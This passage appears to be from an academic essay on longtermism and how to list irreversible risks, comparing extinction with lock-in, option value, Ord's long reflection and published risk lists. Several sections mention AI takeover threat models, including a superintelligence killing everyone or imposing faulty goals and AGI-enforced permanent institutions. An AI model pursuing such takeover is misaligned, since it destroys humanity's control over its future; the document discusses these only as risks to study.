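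Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, defined "our" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life. William Kiely pointed out that under this definition, an AI takeover that killed every human would not count as extinction as long as the AI survived. He therefore ignored the definition when he voted. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had written with Ord on defining existential catastrophe, kept to it. He thought that most AI risk did not involve the end of intelligent life from Earth, so nearly all work on it belonged under improving the futures in which "we" survive. He regarded future war as the main threat of literal extinction.

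Tremlett considered changing the definition of extinction to include a takeover by unconscious AI but exclude a future full of morally valuable digital minds. Cotton-Barratt objected that people who disagreed about what is valuable would then disagree about what extinction is. Another participant, Maxime Riché, argued that increasing the value of surviving futures is a way to reduce existential risk. People who agreed about every fact and value could therefore still vote differently if they defined these terms differently.

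Much of the remaining disagreement was about what people can achieve. Several participants thought improving the future mattered more than preventing extinction but was much harder. One accepted that moving from 98% to 99% of the possible value is worth as much as moving from 0% to 1%, but doubted we can predict which actions would have that effect. He thought extinction was one of the very few things whose effects would clearly last. Zach Groff disagreed, suggesting that designing political processes for digital minds, or democratic institutions suited to AI, might be nearly as tractable as preventing extinction.

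Participants also disagreed about whether people are already working toward a worthwhile future. Derek Shiller thought that everyone has reason to worry about extinction, while few people are thinking about how to reach such a future. Another participant replied that almost every political movement tries to steer humanity in a better direction. Shiller answered that most of them assume the world will stay much as it has been for the past fifty years, and that far fewer people are planning for a time when AGI is common.

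Some participants rejected the assumption that survival is good. Those who expected the future to contain more suffering than happiness saw little benefit in making survival more likely, though they could still support improving the future. In the survive-and-flourish model, they would assign *F* a negative value, so raising *S* would make matters worse.

Tremlett was uneasy about shaping the future beyond ensuring there is one. He wrote that visions of a good future that would have seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad to him now, and that ours may look no better to our descendants. But he thought most moral views favour preventing extinction. Kenneth Diao called this self-defeating, because if every generation's idea of a good future is so unreliable, we have less reason to expect the future to be worth saving. Tremlett's worry, however, applies most strongly to making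 today's ideals permanent. It is a much weaker objection to stopping someone else from doing so, as the opponents of the world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example would be trying to do.

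## The case for listing extinction alone

Tremlett's reluctance to shape the future beyond making sure there is one suggests listing only extinction. Defenders of such a list can say that extinction is the outcome most certain to be permanent, that it has the clearest boundary, and that people with very different values all want to prevent it.

### How sharp the boundary is

We can tell whether humanity is extinct by checking whether anyone is alive, but we need a theory of value to judge whether a civilization has realized only a small part of its possible value. This sharp boundary also makes it easier to measure progress against extinction risk, in a way that would be impossible for progress on civilization's values. Greaves and MacAskill describe the Spaceguard Survey, which NASA began in 1996 to find asteroids that might hit Earth. By 2012 it had cost $71 million and tracked more than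 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across.

But even when we know exactly what to prevent, the value of preventing it depends on how many future people we expect. Greaves and MacAskill cite a 1-in-150-million chance that an undiscovered asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide will hit the Earth in the next hundred years, and a cost of at most $1.2 billion to find any that remain. They assume an impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction and advance warning would reduce this chance by a twentieth. If we expect 10<sup>24</sup> future people, each $100 spent on the search adds about 300,000 lives. If we expect only 10<sup>14</sup>, it adds 0.00003 lives, while $100 spent on malaria nets saves about 0.025 lives in the near future.

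The boundary is also less clear if humanity has successors, as participants in the 2025 debate found when they tried to define extinction. Greaves and MacAskill count non-biological descendants with comparable moral status as human. Under that definition, we cannot classify a machine takeover without first judging the machines' moral status. The boundary is therefore clear for asteroids and viruses but much less clear for AI.

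### The claim that everything else washes out

A better argument for listing extinction alone is that an extinct species does not return, while empires and constitutions eventually fall. Greaves and MacAskill discuss a general form of this worry, the "washing-out hypothesis", which holds that the differences our actions make to expected value shrink so quickly over time that their near-term effects usually matter most. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi consider a version that exempts extinction, which they call "persistence scepticism". On this view, the expected effects of even a world war or a global dictatorship would eventually fade.

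The claim is about expected effects. Even a decision about where to go shopping can change which people are born centuries from now, so its actual effects may never fade. But we have no idea whether those distant effects will be good or bad, so they plausibly cancel out when we compare our options. A persistence sceptic thinks the distant effects of reforms and revolutions are also too unpredictable to guide our choices.

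There is some evidence that long-range forecasts are unreliable. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, notes that experts' political and economic forecasts are often very poor, in some contexts little better than chance, and that forecasts become less accurate over longer periods. He also finds it hard to think of anyone who successfully predicted the effects of their choices centuries in advance. However, researchers have no body of forecasts for more than a century ahead, so the evidence about accuracy comes from much shorter periods.

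Tarsney considers two reasons we might fail to improve the far future. We might lack the power, or we might have it but not know how to use it. He finds the second much more plausible, because someone who knew the true chances of every outcome could write a book of instructions for the world's most influential people, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it.

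An action makes a lasting difference only if the better state it brings about persists and the worse state it prevents would also have persisted. A reform fails the first condition if the next government repeals it, and the second if another government would have introduced it ten years later anyway. Preventing extinction clearly meets the second condition, because a world without people would probably stay that way for a very long time. It meets the first only if humanity also survives later dangers.

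### The reply from attractor states

Greaves and MacAskill reply by describing what it would take for an effect not to wash out. They picture history as a path through the set of all possible states of the world. Some regions of this set, also called attractor states, are persistent, meaning that once the world enters one, we should expect it to stay there for an extremely long time. If the world might soon settle into either of two such regions, one much better than the other, and we can change the odds, our influence will last as long as the world stays in the region it enters.

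Suppose that by 2100 the world will settle into either a free society or a tyranny, and that each would last 100 million years. A campaign raises the chance of the free society from 50% to 51%. In expectation, it replaces a million years of tyranny with a million years of freedom. Both futures have people in them, so the argument does not depend on extinction.

But the argument does not show that any society could be so stable. The oldest institutions that Greaves and MacAskill mention are evidence of stability only over much shorter periods. The King's School in Canterbury dates from 597, and Texas has had a fund for its public schools since 1854. If funds like these had a 2% chance of failing each year, the Texas fund would have had only about a 1-in-30 chance of surviving until now, so Greaves and MacAskill think the annual risk is probably lower. Yet even an institution with an average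 lifespan of 10,000 years and a constant annual risk of failure would have less than a 1-in-10<sup>43</sup> chance of lasting a million years.

MacAskill and Assadi therefore rely on two mechanisms with no historical precedent. The first is institutions enforced by AGI. A digital system can make exact copies of itself, store them in many places and compare itself with the original to check that its goals have not changed. A world power with such a system might be able to enforce a constitution indefinitely. The second is territory in space. If star systems are as easy to defend as MacAskill and Assadi expect, the first division of space could be permanent. Defenders could threaten to destroy the resources attackers wanted.

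MacAskill and Assadi think that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, and that earlier events could affect what becomes permanent. For example, a dictator might hold power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then obtain AGI. If each of the last two steps had a 50% chance of success, there would be a 1-in-4 chance that an apparently temporary dictatorship became permanent.

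Both mechanisms are contested and depend on technologies that do not yet exist. Checking an AI system against a stored copy could prevent its goals from drifting by accident, but it would not stop rulers from deliberately changing them or enemies from destroying the system. The claim about space requires defenders to keep their advantage for as long as the resources last. Even if lock-in happens, we may not know in advance which features of society will become permanent or how to influence them. Anyone who adds a non-extinction outcome to the list therefore needs to explain what would keep it in place.

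### Tarsney's model of fading influence

Tarsney's model can put numbers on this dispute. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. The first is to fund public health programmes in poor countries, which he assumes would produce 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equivalent to one year of life in good health. The second is to fund research on preventing pandemics, in the hope of making humanity more likely to survive the next thousand years.

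He deliberately makes assumptions unfavourable to the second option. He thinks that if humanity devoted all its labour to survival for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving that long by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so he assumes the research would raise the chance by 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>.

The model then allows for what Tarsney calls exogenous nullifying events, after which it no longer matters whether the research succeeded. A later war might destroy the civilization that the research had saved. Alternatively, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved or arrived from elsewhere to take its place. Let *r* be the yearly rate of such events, *p* the increase in the chance of survival and *v*(*t*) the value of civilization per year at time *t*. The chance that no nullifying event has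 happened by time *t* is e<sup>−*rt*</sup>, so the expected value of the research is

*p* ∫ *v*(*t*) e<sup>−*rt*</sup> d*t*

Here *t* starts a thousand years from now. The factor e<sup>−*rt*</sup> works like a discount rate, and even a small *r* eventually reduces the value of later years to almost nothing.

If humanity stays on Earth and the value of each year remains constant, the integral is *v*/*r*. An earlier draft of the paper, *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2020), assumes that civilization on Earth produces 6 billion QALYs a year. Multiplying this by 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> gives 0.00012 QALYs a year for the research. At that rate, the research would take about 83 million years to match the 10,000 QALYs from public health, so *r* would have to be below about 0.000000012 a year.

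The research does much better if humanity settles other stars. Tarsney assumes that settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light and that the average star supports 300 million people. Resources then grow roughly with the cube of time. Thornley's *Summary* gives the results for both cases, and for an Earth-bound future with less cautious assumptions. The table adds the average wait for the first nullifying event at each threshold.

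| Assumptions | The research does more good if *r* is below | Average wait at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity stays on Earth and each year is worth what it is today | 0.000000012 a year | 83 million years |
| Humanity stays on Earth, each year is worth 100 times as much, and the research reduces risk by 1 in 10 billion | 0.006 a year | 170 years |
| Humanity settles other stars | 0.000135 a year | 7,400 years |

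Nobody knows the value of *r*. In the 2020 draft, Tarsney was reasonably confident that it was below 0.01 a year, but he could not rule out a value so small that it would make no difference for trillions of years. Estimates of how often intelligent civilizations arise in the universe span more than 200 orders of magnitude. This uncertainty also complicates the claim that extinction is the surest permanent outcome, because another civilization might arise even if human beings never return.

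Uncertainty about *r* raises the expected value of the research, because the research would be worth so much if *r* were very low. Thornley describes someone who thinks humanity has a 1-in-1,000 chance of settling the stars. If it does, they give a 1-in-1,000 chance to *r* being at most one in a million, and a 1-in-a-million chance to each star supporting 10<sup>25</sup> lives at a time. For this person, the research has over a hundred billion times the expected value of the public health programmes. But if the last two possibilities are independent, the chance of all three is only one in a trillion. Tarsney concludes that longtermism survives the challenge if we are willing to act on such tiny probabilities, and that whether it does is less clear if we are not.

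Tarsney chose extinction as his example because it is easy to quantify, but his model also applies to improvements in institutions and values. Comparing the two helps show why someone might list extinction alone. Suppose humanity stays on Earth, and a reform makes every year 5% better but has a 1% chance of being undone each year. The reform lasts a hundred years on average, so it is worth 5 extra years of civilization. If survival has only a one-in-a-million chance of being undone each year, it is worth a million years, or 200,000 times as much.

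A reform cannot outlast the civilization it improves, so survival will always have some advantage in persistence. But if a lock-in made the reform as durable as civilization itself, the reform would be worth 50,000 years, and the ratio would fall from 200,000 to 20. The remaining factor of 20 is the difference between losing 5% of a future and losing all of it. A list of permanent outcomes would have to include the reform unless drastic loss were also a criterion for inclusion.

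### Why persistence scepticism does not support maxipok

MacAskill and Assadi point out that persistence scepticism does not support maxipok, because it implies that only extinction has permanent effects, not existential catastrophes in general. Even the effects of a dictatorship that appears to be permanent would eventually fade. The view supports only a narrower rule that they call Max-PS, which is to maximize the probability that human-originating civilization survives.

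An AI takeover that killed every human might leave behind a civilization that humans started, so Max-PS would not lead people to work on AI alignment. Someone who wants to list all of Bostrom's existential catastrophes therefore has to accept that some conditions other than extinction can last. They may still exclude smaller changes, but they need a reason other than impermanence.

This is not an objection for someone who wants to list extinction alone. Max-PS is the rule they should want, although what it omits may surprise them. They can include an AI takeover that kills everyone by defining extinction as the end of the human species, but persistence scepticism does not explain why that outcome would matter in the long run if civilization continued.

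### What it is worth to survive one century

Preventing extinction this century does not prevent it in the next. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, uses a simple model to show how much this matters. As Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, acknowledges, the model builds on work by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. It has three assumptions:

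- Every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*.
- Every century carries the same risk of catastrophe, *r*.
- Every catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value follows it.

Humanity has a 1 − *r* chance of surviving this century, a (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> chance of also surviving the next, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

*V* = *v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

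With a 0.1% risk, for example, the future is worth 999*v*.

Now suppose that we remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. If humanity does survive, it gains the value of this century and of the future that follows, which is *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, or *v*/*r*. Multiplying the two gives

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

Halving this century's risk adds the same value whether the risk is high or low. Halving a 20% risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5*v*, a gain of 0.5*v*. Halving a 2% risk adds only 1 point, but the future is worth 50*v*, so the gain is still 0.5*v*. Removing all of this century's risk therefore adds only one century, as in the earlier example.

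Thorstad shows that more generous assumptions often make little difference if risk is high. If each century is worth more than the last, so that the tenth from now is worth ten times as much as this one, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is still worth only 0.5*v*. Cutting the risk by 10% in every future century is worth about 0.56*v*. The value rises greatly only if risk soon falls to a very low level and stays there, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. If the 20% risk lasts two centuries and then drops to 0.1%, a 10% cut this century is worth 16*v*, but it is worth only 0.1*v* if the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries.

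He compares this to a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend and a long, happy life will follow, it makes sense to spend a great deal on staying alive. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad doubts that risk will fall far enough and soon enough. People who think today's risk is high usually blame powerful new technologies, and future technologies will be even more powerful. Carl Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad finds little explanation of how wisdom would make risk many times lower. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. Thorstad replies that the worst risks come from technology rather than consumption, and that countries tend to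 spend too little on safety when the whole world shares the benefit.

He does not try to assess whether AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilization under a single authority capable of managing the risks. This possibility is a problem for the narrow list because such an authority would have to last a very long time, and persistence sceptics doubt that any institution can. These sceptics could instead hope that settling many star systems would protect humanity without a lasting institution. But if nothing keeps risk low, preventing extinction this century does not have astronomical value.

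### Halving a 20% risk or improving the future by 5%

A short future reduces the value of both preventing extinction and improving the future, so Thorstad's result does not by itself favour improving the future. The following calculation is not from Thorstad's paper. Let *A* be the value of everything that follows if humanity survives this century, including the century itself. With a 20% risk of extinction, the expected value of the future is 0.8*A*.

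If *A* is the value of the future should humanity survive, halving a 20% risk of extinction raises the future's expected value from 0.8*A* to 0.9*A*, a gain of 0.1*A*. Leaving the risk unchanged and making the whole future 5% better raises it to 0.84*A*, a gain of 0.04*A*. Halving the risk is therefore worth 2.5 times as much, whether humanity can expect to last for five centuries or a billion years.

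It does depend on the level of risk:

| Risk of extinction this century | Gain from halving the risk | Gain from a lasting 5% improvement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1*A* | 0.04*A* | 2.5 |
| 10% | 0.05*A* | 0.045*A* | 1.1 |
| 1% | 0.005*A* | 0.0495*A* | 0.1 |

Halving the risk and making the improvement are equally good if the risk is about 9%. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% should consider the improvement about ten times as valuable as halving the risk. In Thorstad's model, halving the risk has the same value at every level of risk, but its value relative to the improvement depends on how high the risk is.

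The comparison also assumes that the improvement lasts as long as humanity does. In Thorstad's model, an improvement that ended with this century would be worth only 5% of 0.8*v*, or 0.04*v*. Halving the 20% risk would then be worth 12.5 times as much, and the ratio would be far higher if humanity had a longer future. The case for listing extinction alone is therefore strong if improvements fade, but a factor of 2.5 is too small to justify leaving a lasting improvement off the list. A lasting 5% improvement would produce more value per dollar if it cost less than two-fifths as much as halving the risk.

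### Whether people agree about extinction

Almost everyone thinks it would be terrible if everyone alive today died, but they may disagree about whether extinction is much worse than a disaster that leaves some survivors.

One source of disagreement is the person-affecting approach to population ethics, which is based on the principle that an outcome cannot be worse unless it is worse for someone. Parfit rejected this principle. Greaves and MacAskill explain that, on this approach, extinction in itself is neutral at worst, although the deaths that cause it may be dreadful. The approach gives no weight to the immense future that makes extinction special for other longtermists.

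The same approach gives more support to improving lives that will exist anyway. Suppose ten billion people will be alive in 2300 under either of two governments, but will live much better under the first. Greaves and MacAskill argue that most plausible views in population ethics favour the first government. This also holds for people who expect the future to contain more suffering than happiness.

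Different governments would lead different people to be born, which complicates the comparison. A "narrow" person-affecting view compares outcomes only for people who exist in both, so it gives no grounds for calling the first government better for the people of 2300. Under a "wide" view, the first government is better, because each person in one outcome is matched with a person in the other and the comparison is between how well their lives go. Greaves and MacAskill reject the narrow view as implausible because it makes any two outcomes with different people incomparable. Someone who accepts it will have little reason to list either extinction in the distant future or a badly governed distant future.

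Listing extinction alone therefore favors some moral views over others. Person-affecting views deny that extinction has long-term importance, yet the list includes it and leaves out other outcomes that many of these views would count as serious harms.

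## Irreversible outcomes and irreversible decisions

Extinction, permanent collapse and lock-in are outcomes that governments, companies and individuals can only make more or less likely through their decisions. A permanent outcome can result from a decision that could have been reversed. People who want to act on a list of irreversible risks therefore need to know which decisions lead to each outcome and which of those decisions they could reverse.

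### How outcomes and decisions come apart

A permanent outcome can occur without anyone deciding on it, as in Bostrom's description of how competition among machine intelligences could wear away a civilization's value. Each owner might replace a slow, happy machine with a faster one that feels nothing, and could switch back the next day. The resulting loss belongs on a list of outcomes, but the closest entry on a list of decisions would be the competitors' failure to agree on limits while they still could.

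A decision that people can reverse may still risk a permanent outcome. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a discovery that makes widespread destruction easy and leaves no effective defence. A government can stop funding a line of research, but it can't undo such a discovery once someone has made it.

Some irrevocable decisions turn out well. A laboratory that publishes the recipe for a safe vaccine can't withdraw it once others have copied it. A list of everything irrevocable would include this decision alongside publishing the recipe for a lethal virus, so a useful list must also take into account what could go wrong.

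Finally, delay can close options. Bostrom's hovering rocket illustrates this, since it can hover only until its fuel runs out. Similarly, governments might put off a treaty on who may own asteroids until companies have claimed the best ones. That division might be as hard to undo as a treaty, even though no government voted for it.

### Side effects and deliberate choices

These cases suggest that extinction appears on lists of decisions mostly as a side effect, while institutions and values appear as things people deliberately choose.

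The claim about extinction is largely right. Governments build nuclear weapons to deter enemies, and biologists study viruses to prevent disease. The exceptions are a few people who might want to kill everyone, and the unlikely case Bostrom mentions in which humanity decides, after long deliberation, to end its existence.

The claim about institutions and values is weaker. The delegates who wrote the US Constitution did choose an institution, but nobody planned the lasting influence of Christian morality. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests that whichever country or international project controls superintelligence might gradually become something like a world government. Its founders might have meant only to build a machine. He also points out that the Outer Space Treaty names the Moon first and adds everything else in space almost in passing, although the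 rest of the solar system holds far more resources. Diplomats chose that wording deliberately, but it could end up governing matters they hardly considered.

The distinction still affects what people can do about an entry on a risk list. Someone whose work might accidentally cause extinction has every reason to listen to a warning. But someone founding an institution to make their values permanent already knows it may last forever and wants it to, so a warning won't be enough and opponents will need to bargain or resist.

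### Option value

When a decision cannot be reversed and its results are uncertain, keeping the choice open has a value of its own. Economists worked this out for environmental problems in two 1974 papers, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and one by Claude Henry.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the basic model. A planner can develop a piece of land now, or preserve it and decide again later. Development is permanent. The planner does not yet know what the land will be worth in the later period, but will find out when that period begins. Let *P* be its later value if preserved and *D* its later value if developed. The option value is

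E[max(*P*, *D*)] − max(E[*P*], E[*D*])

where E means the expected value. The first term is what the planner can expect from learning the values and then choosing. The second is what the planner can expect from choosing on the averages alone. The difference is never negative, because someone who picks the better use in each case can't do worse than someone who picks the same use in every case.

For example, suppose developing a valley now brings in 10 at once and makes it worth 50 later. Preserving it brings in nothing now and leaves it worth either 90 or zero later, with equal chances, for an average of 45. A planner who looks only at averages will develop at once, for a total of 60. But a planner who waits will keep the valley if it proves to be worth 90 and develop it for 50 if not. The average of 90 and 50 is 70, so waiting is better. Waiting without learning the preserved valley's value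 would yield only 50, so the option value is 70 − 50, or 20.

Waiting improves the total by only 10, however, because the planner gives up the 10 that immediate development would have brought. Fisher treats this option value as equivalent to one that the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed for business investments. Traeger (2014) distinguishes the two in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. The environmental measure gives the value of learning if the land is preserved, while the Dixit–Pindyck measure gives the net value of preserving it, which is the figure needed to decide whether to wait.

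The argument holds even if the planner in this example does not dislike risk. But as the OECD explains, it does require uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Waiting has no benefit if the planner cannot learn anything in the meantime.

In Henry's version of the result, a rational person who expects more information later will take a less irreversible position today. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, gave people a choice of investments and found strong support for it. But the result has exceptions. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that it holds more widely than economists had recognized, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption at one time for consumption at another. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, considers a case in which people can't learn by waiting,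 because only an irreversible commitment brings new information.

### Uncertainty about what is valuable

Bostrom applies this reasoning to morality. We may be so confused about what is valuable that we can't yet imagine the best futures, so he sees great option value in preserving and improving our ability to recognize value and steer towards it. He hopes humanity will reach a state with much better judgment, coordination and technology without corrupting its values on the way. Better technology and coordination would give people more options, better judgment would help them understand those options, and uncorrupted values would make them want to choose well. He warns that gaining some technologies before enough insight and coordination might doom any civilization.

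His condition about values has no counterpart in the land model, where the planner's aims stay the same during the wait. A civilization's aims might change. If a dictator took over in the meantime, all the physical possibilities could remain open without anyone in power wanting to use them well. Waiting could then do harm even if people gave up nothing by delaying and learned a great deal.

Bostrom's argument that we must prevent existential catastrophes also applies to smaller losses. A treaty that permanently gives up a tenth of humanity's resources removes some options, and so does a permanent law based on a moral view that may be mistaken. Option value can even be a reason to delay a choice that looks good, if people might soon discover a better one. A list that covers only existential catastrophes would omit such choices.

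### Existential security and the long reflection

Ord bases a three-phase strategy on the idea of keeping options open. Humanity would first reach existential security, which he defines as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". It would then reflect at length on what to do with its future, and only afterwards carry out its plan.

According to *What is existential security*, an online essay that quotes *The Precipice* at length, Ord divides the first phase into preserving humanity's potential and protecting it. He compares this to the difference between fighting the latest fire and making sure fire can never again be a serious threat. He does not think a low but constant risk is enough, because at 1% per century humanity would last only another 100 centuries on average. But if the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth every century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance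 of never suffering an existential catastrophe. The essay adds that a constant risk could also be acceptable if it were tiny, since a risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year adds up to only about 1% over a trillion years.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord says the reflection could last "as long as it needs to be". He argues that later generations can work out what the best world would be, but only people alive today can secure the future.

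Ord also considers the most obvious drawback of a long delay, which is that the universe is expanding and whole galaxies move permanently out of reach each year. He puts the relative loss at only about one part in five billion a year, so a thousand years of reflection would shrink what humanity could reach by about one part in five million.

### When waiting is worth the risk

Suppose humanity has to make an irrevocable choice about its future. The right choice is worth 100 and the wrong one is worth nothing. If people commit now, they have a 0.6 chance of being right, so committing has an expected value of 60. If they wait, the chance rises to 0.9, but the delay reduces the value of the right choice by 1%, to 99. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.9 × 99, or 89.1. With these probabilities, waiting would be a mistake only if the delay reduced the value by more than a third.

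While they wait, however, they might lose the choice, perhaps because they die out or because someone else makes it for them. If the chance of this is *q* and the result is worth nothing, waiting is better when

(1 − *q*) × 89.1 > 60

which means that *q* must be below about 33%. The table shows how this limit moves when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Waiting is better if the chance of losing the choice is below |
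|---|---|
| Original example | 33% |
| Waiting raises the chance of being right only to 0.65 | 7% |
| Losing the choice leads to a future worth 30 | 49% |
| Losing the choice leads to a future worth −100 | 15% |

Only the extra danger caused by waiting affects the comparison. If an asteroid has a 10% chance of killing everyone whether or not people have committed, that risk lowers both 60 and 89.1 by a tenth and doesn't change which is larger.

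The 1% loss is a generous allowance if it stands for lost galaxies, since at Ord's rate it would take about 50 million years to lose that much. The risk of losing the choice while waiting matters far more. If the reflection lasts a thousand years, a 33% limit on that risk allows about a 1 in 2,500 chance per year, or about 4% per century. Someone who puts the risk at 1% per century should therefore wait a thousand years for this improvement, but someone who puts it at 20% should not. This is a good reason for Ord to put security before reflection.

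People could accept more danger each year if the reflection were shorter. *For A Deep Reflection*, an online essay that defends a version of Ord's proposal, suggests that AI systems might eventually help people make more progress in a few years than they could make alone in a thousand. If ten years were enough, people could accept an almost 4% chance each year of losing the choice. The essay argues that the benefit of reflection could be enormous, because a civilization that had settled the stars a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with it.

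A reader of that essay replied that long chains of reasoning accumulate mistakes unless people check them against experience, in morality as in anything else. The reader therefore preferred to reflect while expanding into space. If thinking alone doesn't teach people enough, waiting might leave the chance of being right at 0.6, which would make waiting worth 59.4, slightly less than committing. This is a serious objection to pure reflection, but it does not justify settling the universe immediately. People could first try different ways of living on a small scale, as long as they could still abandon the ones that failed.

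*Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, another online essay, doubts that humanity could reach or sustain such a pause. A single group that sent out colony ships early might decide the future for everyone. Preventing that could require a strong world authority, which might itself become permanent. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* raises a related problem for Ord's phases. Reducing existential risk may require some of the decisions that people were supposed to leave for the reflection. If so, people can't finish securing the future before they begin to shape it, and for each step towards security they need to weigh the danger it removes against the options it closes.

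### Commitments that expire

People may not have to choose between committing permanently and waiting. MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law and constitution to lapse after 19 years, because he thought the earth belonged to the living generation. MacAskill's more recent example is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began under interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

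If waiting without any agreement brings a 40% chance of losing the choice, waiting in the example is worth only 53.5, less than committing. Suppose a temporary agreement removes this danger but has a 30% chance of becoming permanent, because those who benefit from it refuse to let it lapse. That agreement is worth 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 89.1, or about 80. A temporary agreement can therefore be much better than either alternative, even if people don't entirely trust the expiry date.

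Sometimes it may be better to decide early. *Beyond Existential Risk* mentions both accelerating and postponing irreversible decisions as ways to change how people make them. For instance, countries might agree to share the resources of space more fairly if they decide before they know which of them will get there first.

### Degrees of irreversibility

Most decisions are neither fully reversible nor fully permanent. *Here Are The Pathways*, an online essay about lock-in through AI, uses "lock-in" for features of the world that stay stable for centuries, millennia or longer. It says that even a precise definition would be hard to apply. A rule that lasts for three centuries and one that lasts for a billion years would both count as lock-in, although their effects on the long-term future are very different.

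Irreversibility has at least three dimensions: how much we would have to sacrifice to reverse an outcome, how long reversal would take, and how likely it is to happen. A hypothetical case helps compare them: a future has a total value of 100, spread evenly over a billion years, and a mistake makes it worthless until someone reverses the mistake.

| How people could reverse the mistake | Expected loss |
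|---|---|
| At once and with certainty, at a cost of 1% of the future's value | 1 |
| At no cost and with certainty, but only after a million years | 0.1 |
| At once and at no cost, but with only a 90% chance that they ever do it | 10 |

The long delay reduces the total least, and the 10% chance that nobody ever reverses the mistake reduces it most, although a million years of a worthless world would be terrible for the people living in it. For a very long future, the probability of reversal therefore usually matters more than its speed or what must be given up to achieve it. The probability should reflect whether people will want to reverse the decision as well as whether they can. A contented society that could vote to change its course but doesn't want to has a low chance of reversal.

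### What an entry should record

An entry on a list of irreversible risks should record the decision, the outcome it risks, the chance of reversal, the value at stake and what would be lost by waiting. The table gives these details for two cases. The world government figures are those MacAskill and Assadi assume in their imaginary case.

| | Founding a strong world government | Funding research that could produce a black ball |
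|---|---|---|
| Decision | A permanent transfer of power, hard to revoke | A yearly grant, easy to revoke |
| Outcome risked | Lasting authoritarian control | A cheap weapon that could kill everyone |
| Chance of reversal | None | None once the weapon is widely known |
| Value at stake | 5% of the future | Up to the whole future, multiplied by the chance of such a discovery |
| Cost of waiting | A 1% risk of extinction this century | Later cures and other benefits of the research |

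The chance of reversal refers to the outcome, because an entry that recorded only how easily the funder could cancel the grant would make the research look safe. For drift through competition, waiting is the main danger, so the entry should name the omission that allows the drift, such as the failure to agree on limits, and record when the opportunity to agree will end.

Recording these details separately also makes it easier to see what would change the verdict. MacAskill and Assadi's world government does more harm than good because it removes a 1% risk but permanently reduces the future's value by 5%. The expected loss would shrink if its founders could include a reliable way to dissolve it once the danger had passed. A 50% chance of dissolution would reduce the loss to about 2.5%, which is still too high. The government would be worth founding only if that chance were above about 80%.

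## Which AI-era choices each inclusion rule lists

People who want to list the irreversible choices about advanced AI could use any of four inclusion rules, and the lists would differ a good deal:

- Human extinction: list a choice if it could lead to the death of every human being.
- End of civilization: list it if it could end every civilization that humans started, including one that machines carry on.
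- Existential catastrophe: list it if it could cause extinction or permanently destroy most of humanity's potential.
- Lasting change: list it if it could permanently change the future's expected value by at least 0.1%.

Almost any choice could lead to extinction by some far-fetched route, so the rules about extinction, civilization and catastrophe also need a minimum. Suppose a choice qualifies under these rules only if it changes the chance of the outcome by at least 0.1 percentage points. Under the lasting-change rule, a 0.1% chance of losing everything, a 2% chance of losing 5% and a 10% chance of losing 1% all qualify.

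A rule that lists human extinction may include outcomes that a seemingly broader rule about existential catastrophe leaves out. If machines killed everyone and then built a wonderful civilization, humans would be extinct, but civilization would continue, and some people would deny that an existential catastrophe had occurred.

### Four published lists

Bostrom's 2002 list puts a badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the bangs, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in. In his example, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The shrieks also include a flawed superintelligence, which takes over and pursues its faulty goals, as well as a small group that controls the first superintelligence and uses it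 to impose its own values on the world.

Ord's table in *The Precipice* gives a rough probability for each existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. In 2020 he put unaligned AI at about 1 in 10, higher than any other entry. He put engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 and the total for all risks at about 1 in 6. The table has no separate row for a dictator who controls obedient AI systems.

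MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) has a much broader list. They think AI that can do research might compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and they call the most important problems this would bring "grand challenges". Their ten headings include AI takeover, destructive technologies, digital minds and space. They also list abundance, because people could miss a chance to share enormous new wealth.

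A grand challenge in this sense does not have to be permanent. For example, AI-written propaganda might mislead voters for ten years and then stop working as people learned to distrust it. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds the 0.1% threshold, and its own list includes only events that could affect the future indefinitely. The table compares the four lists.

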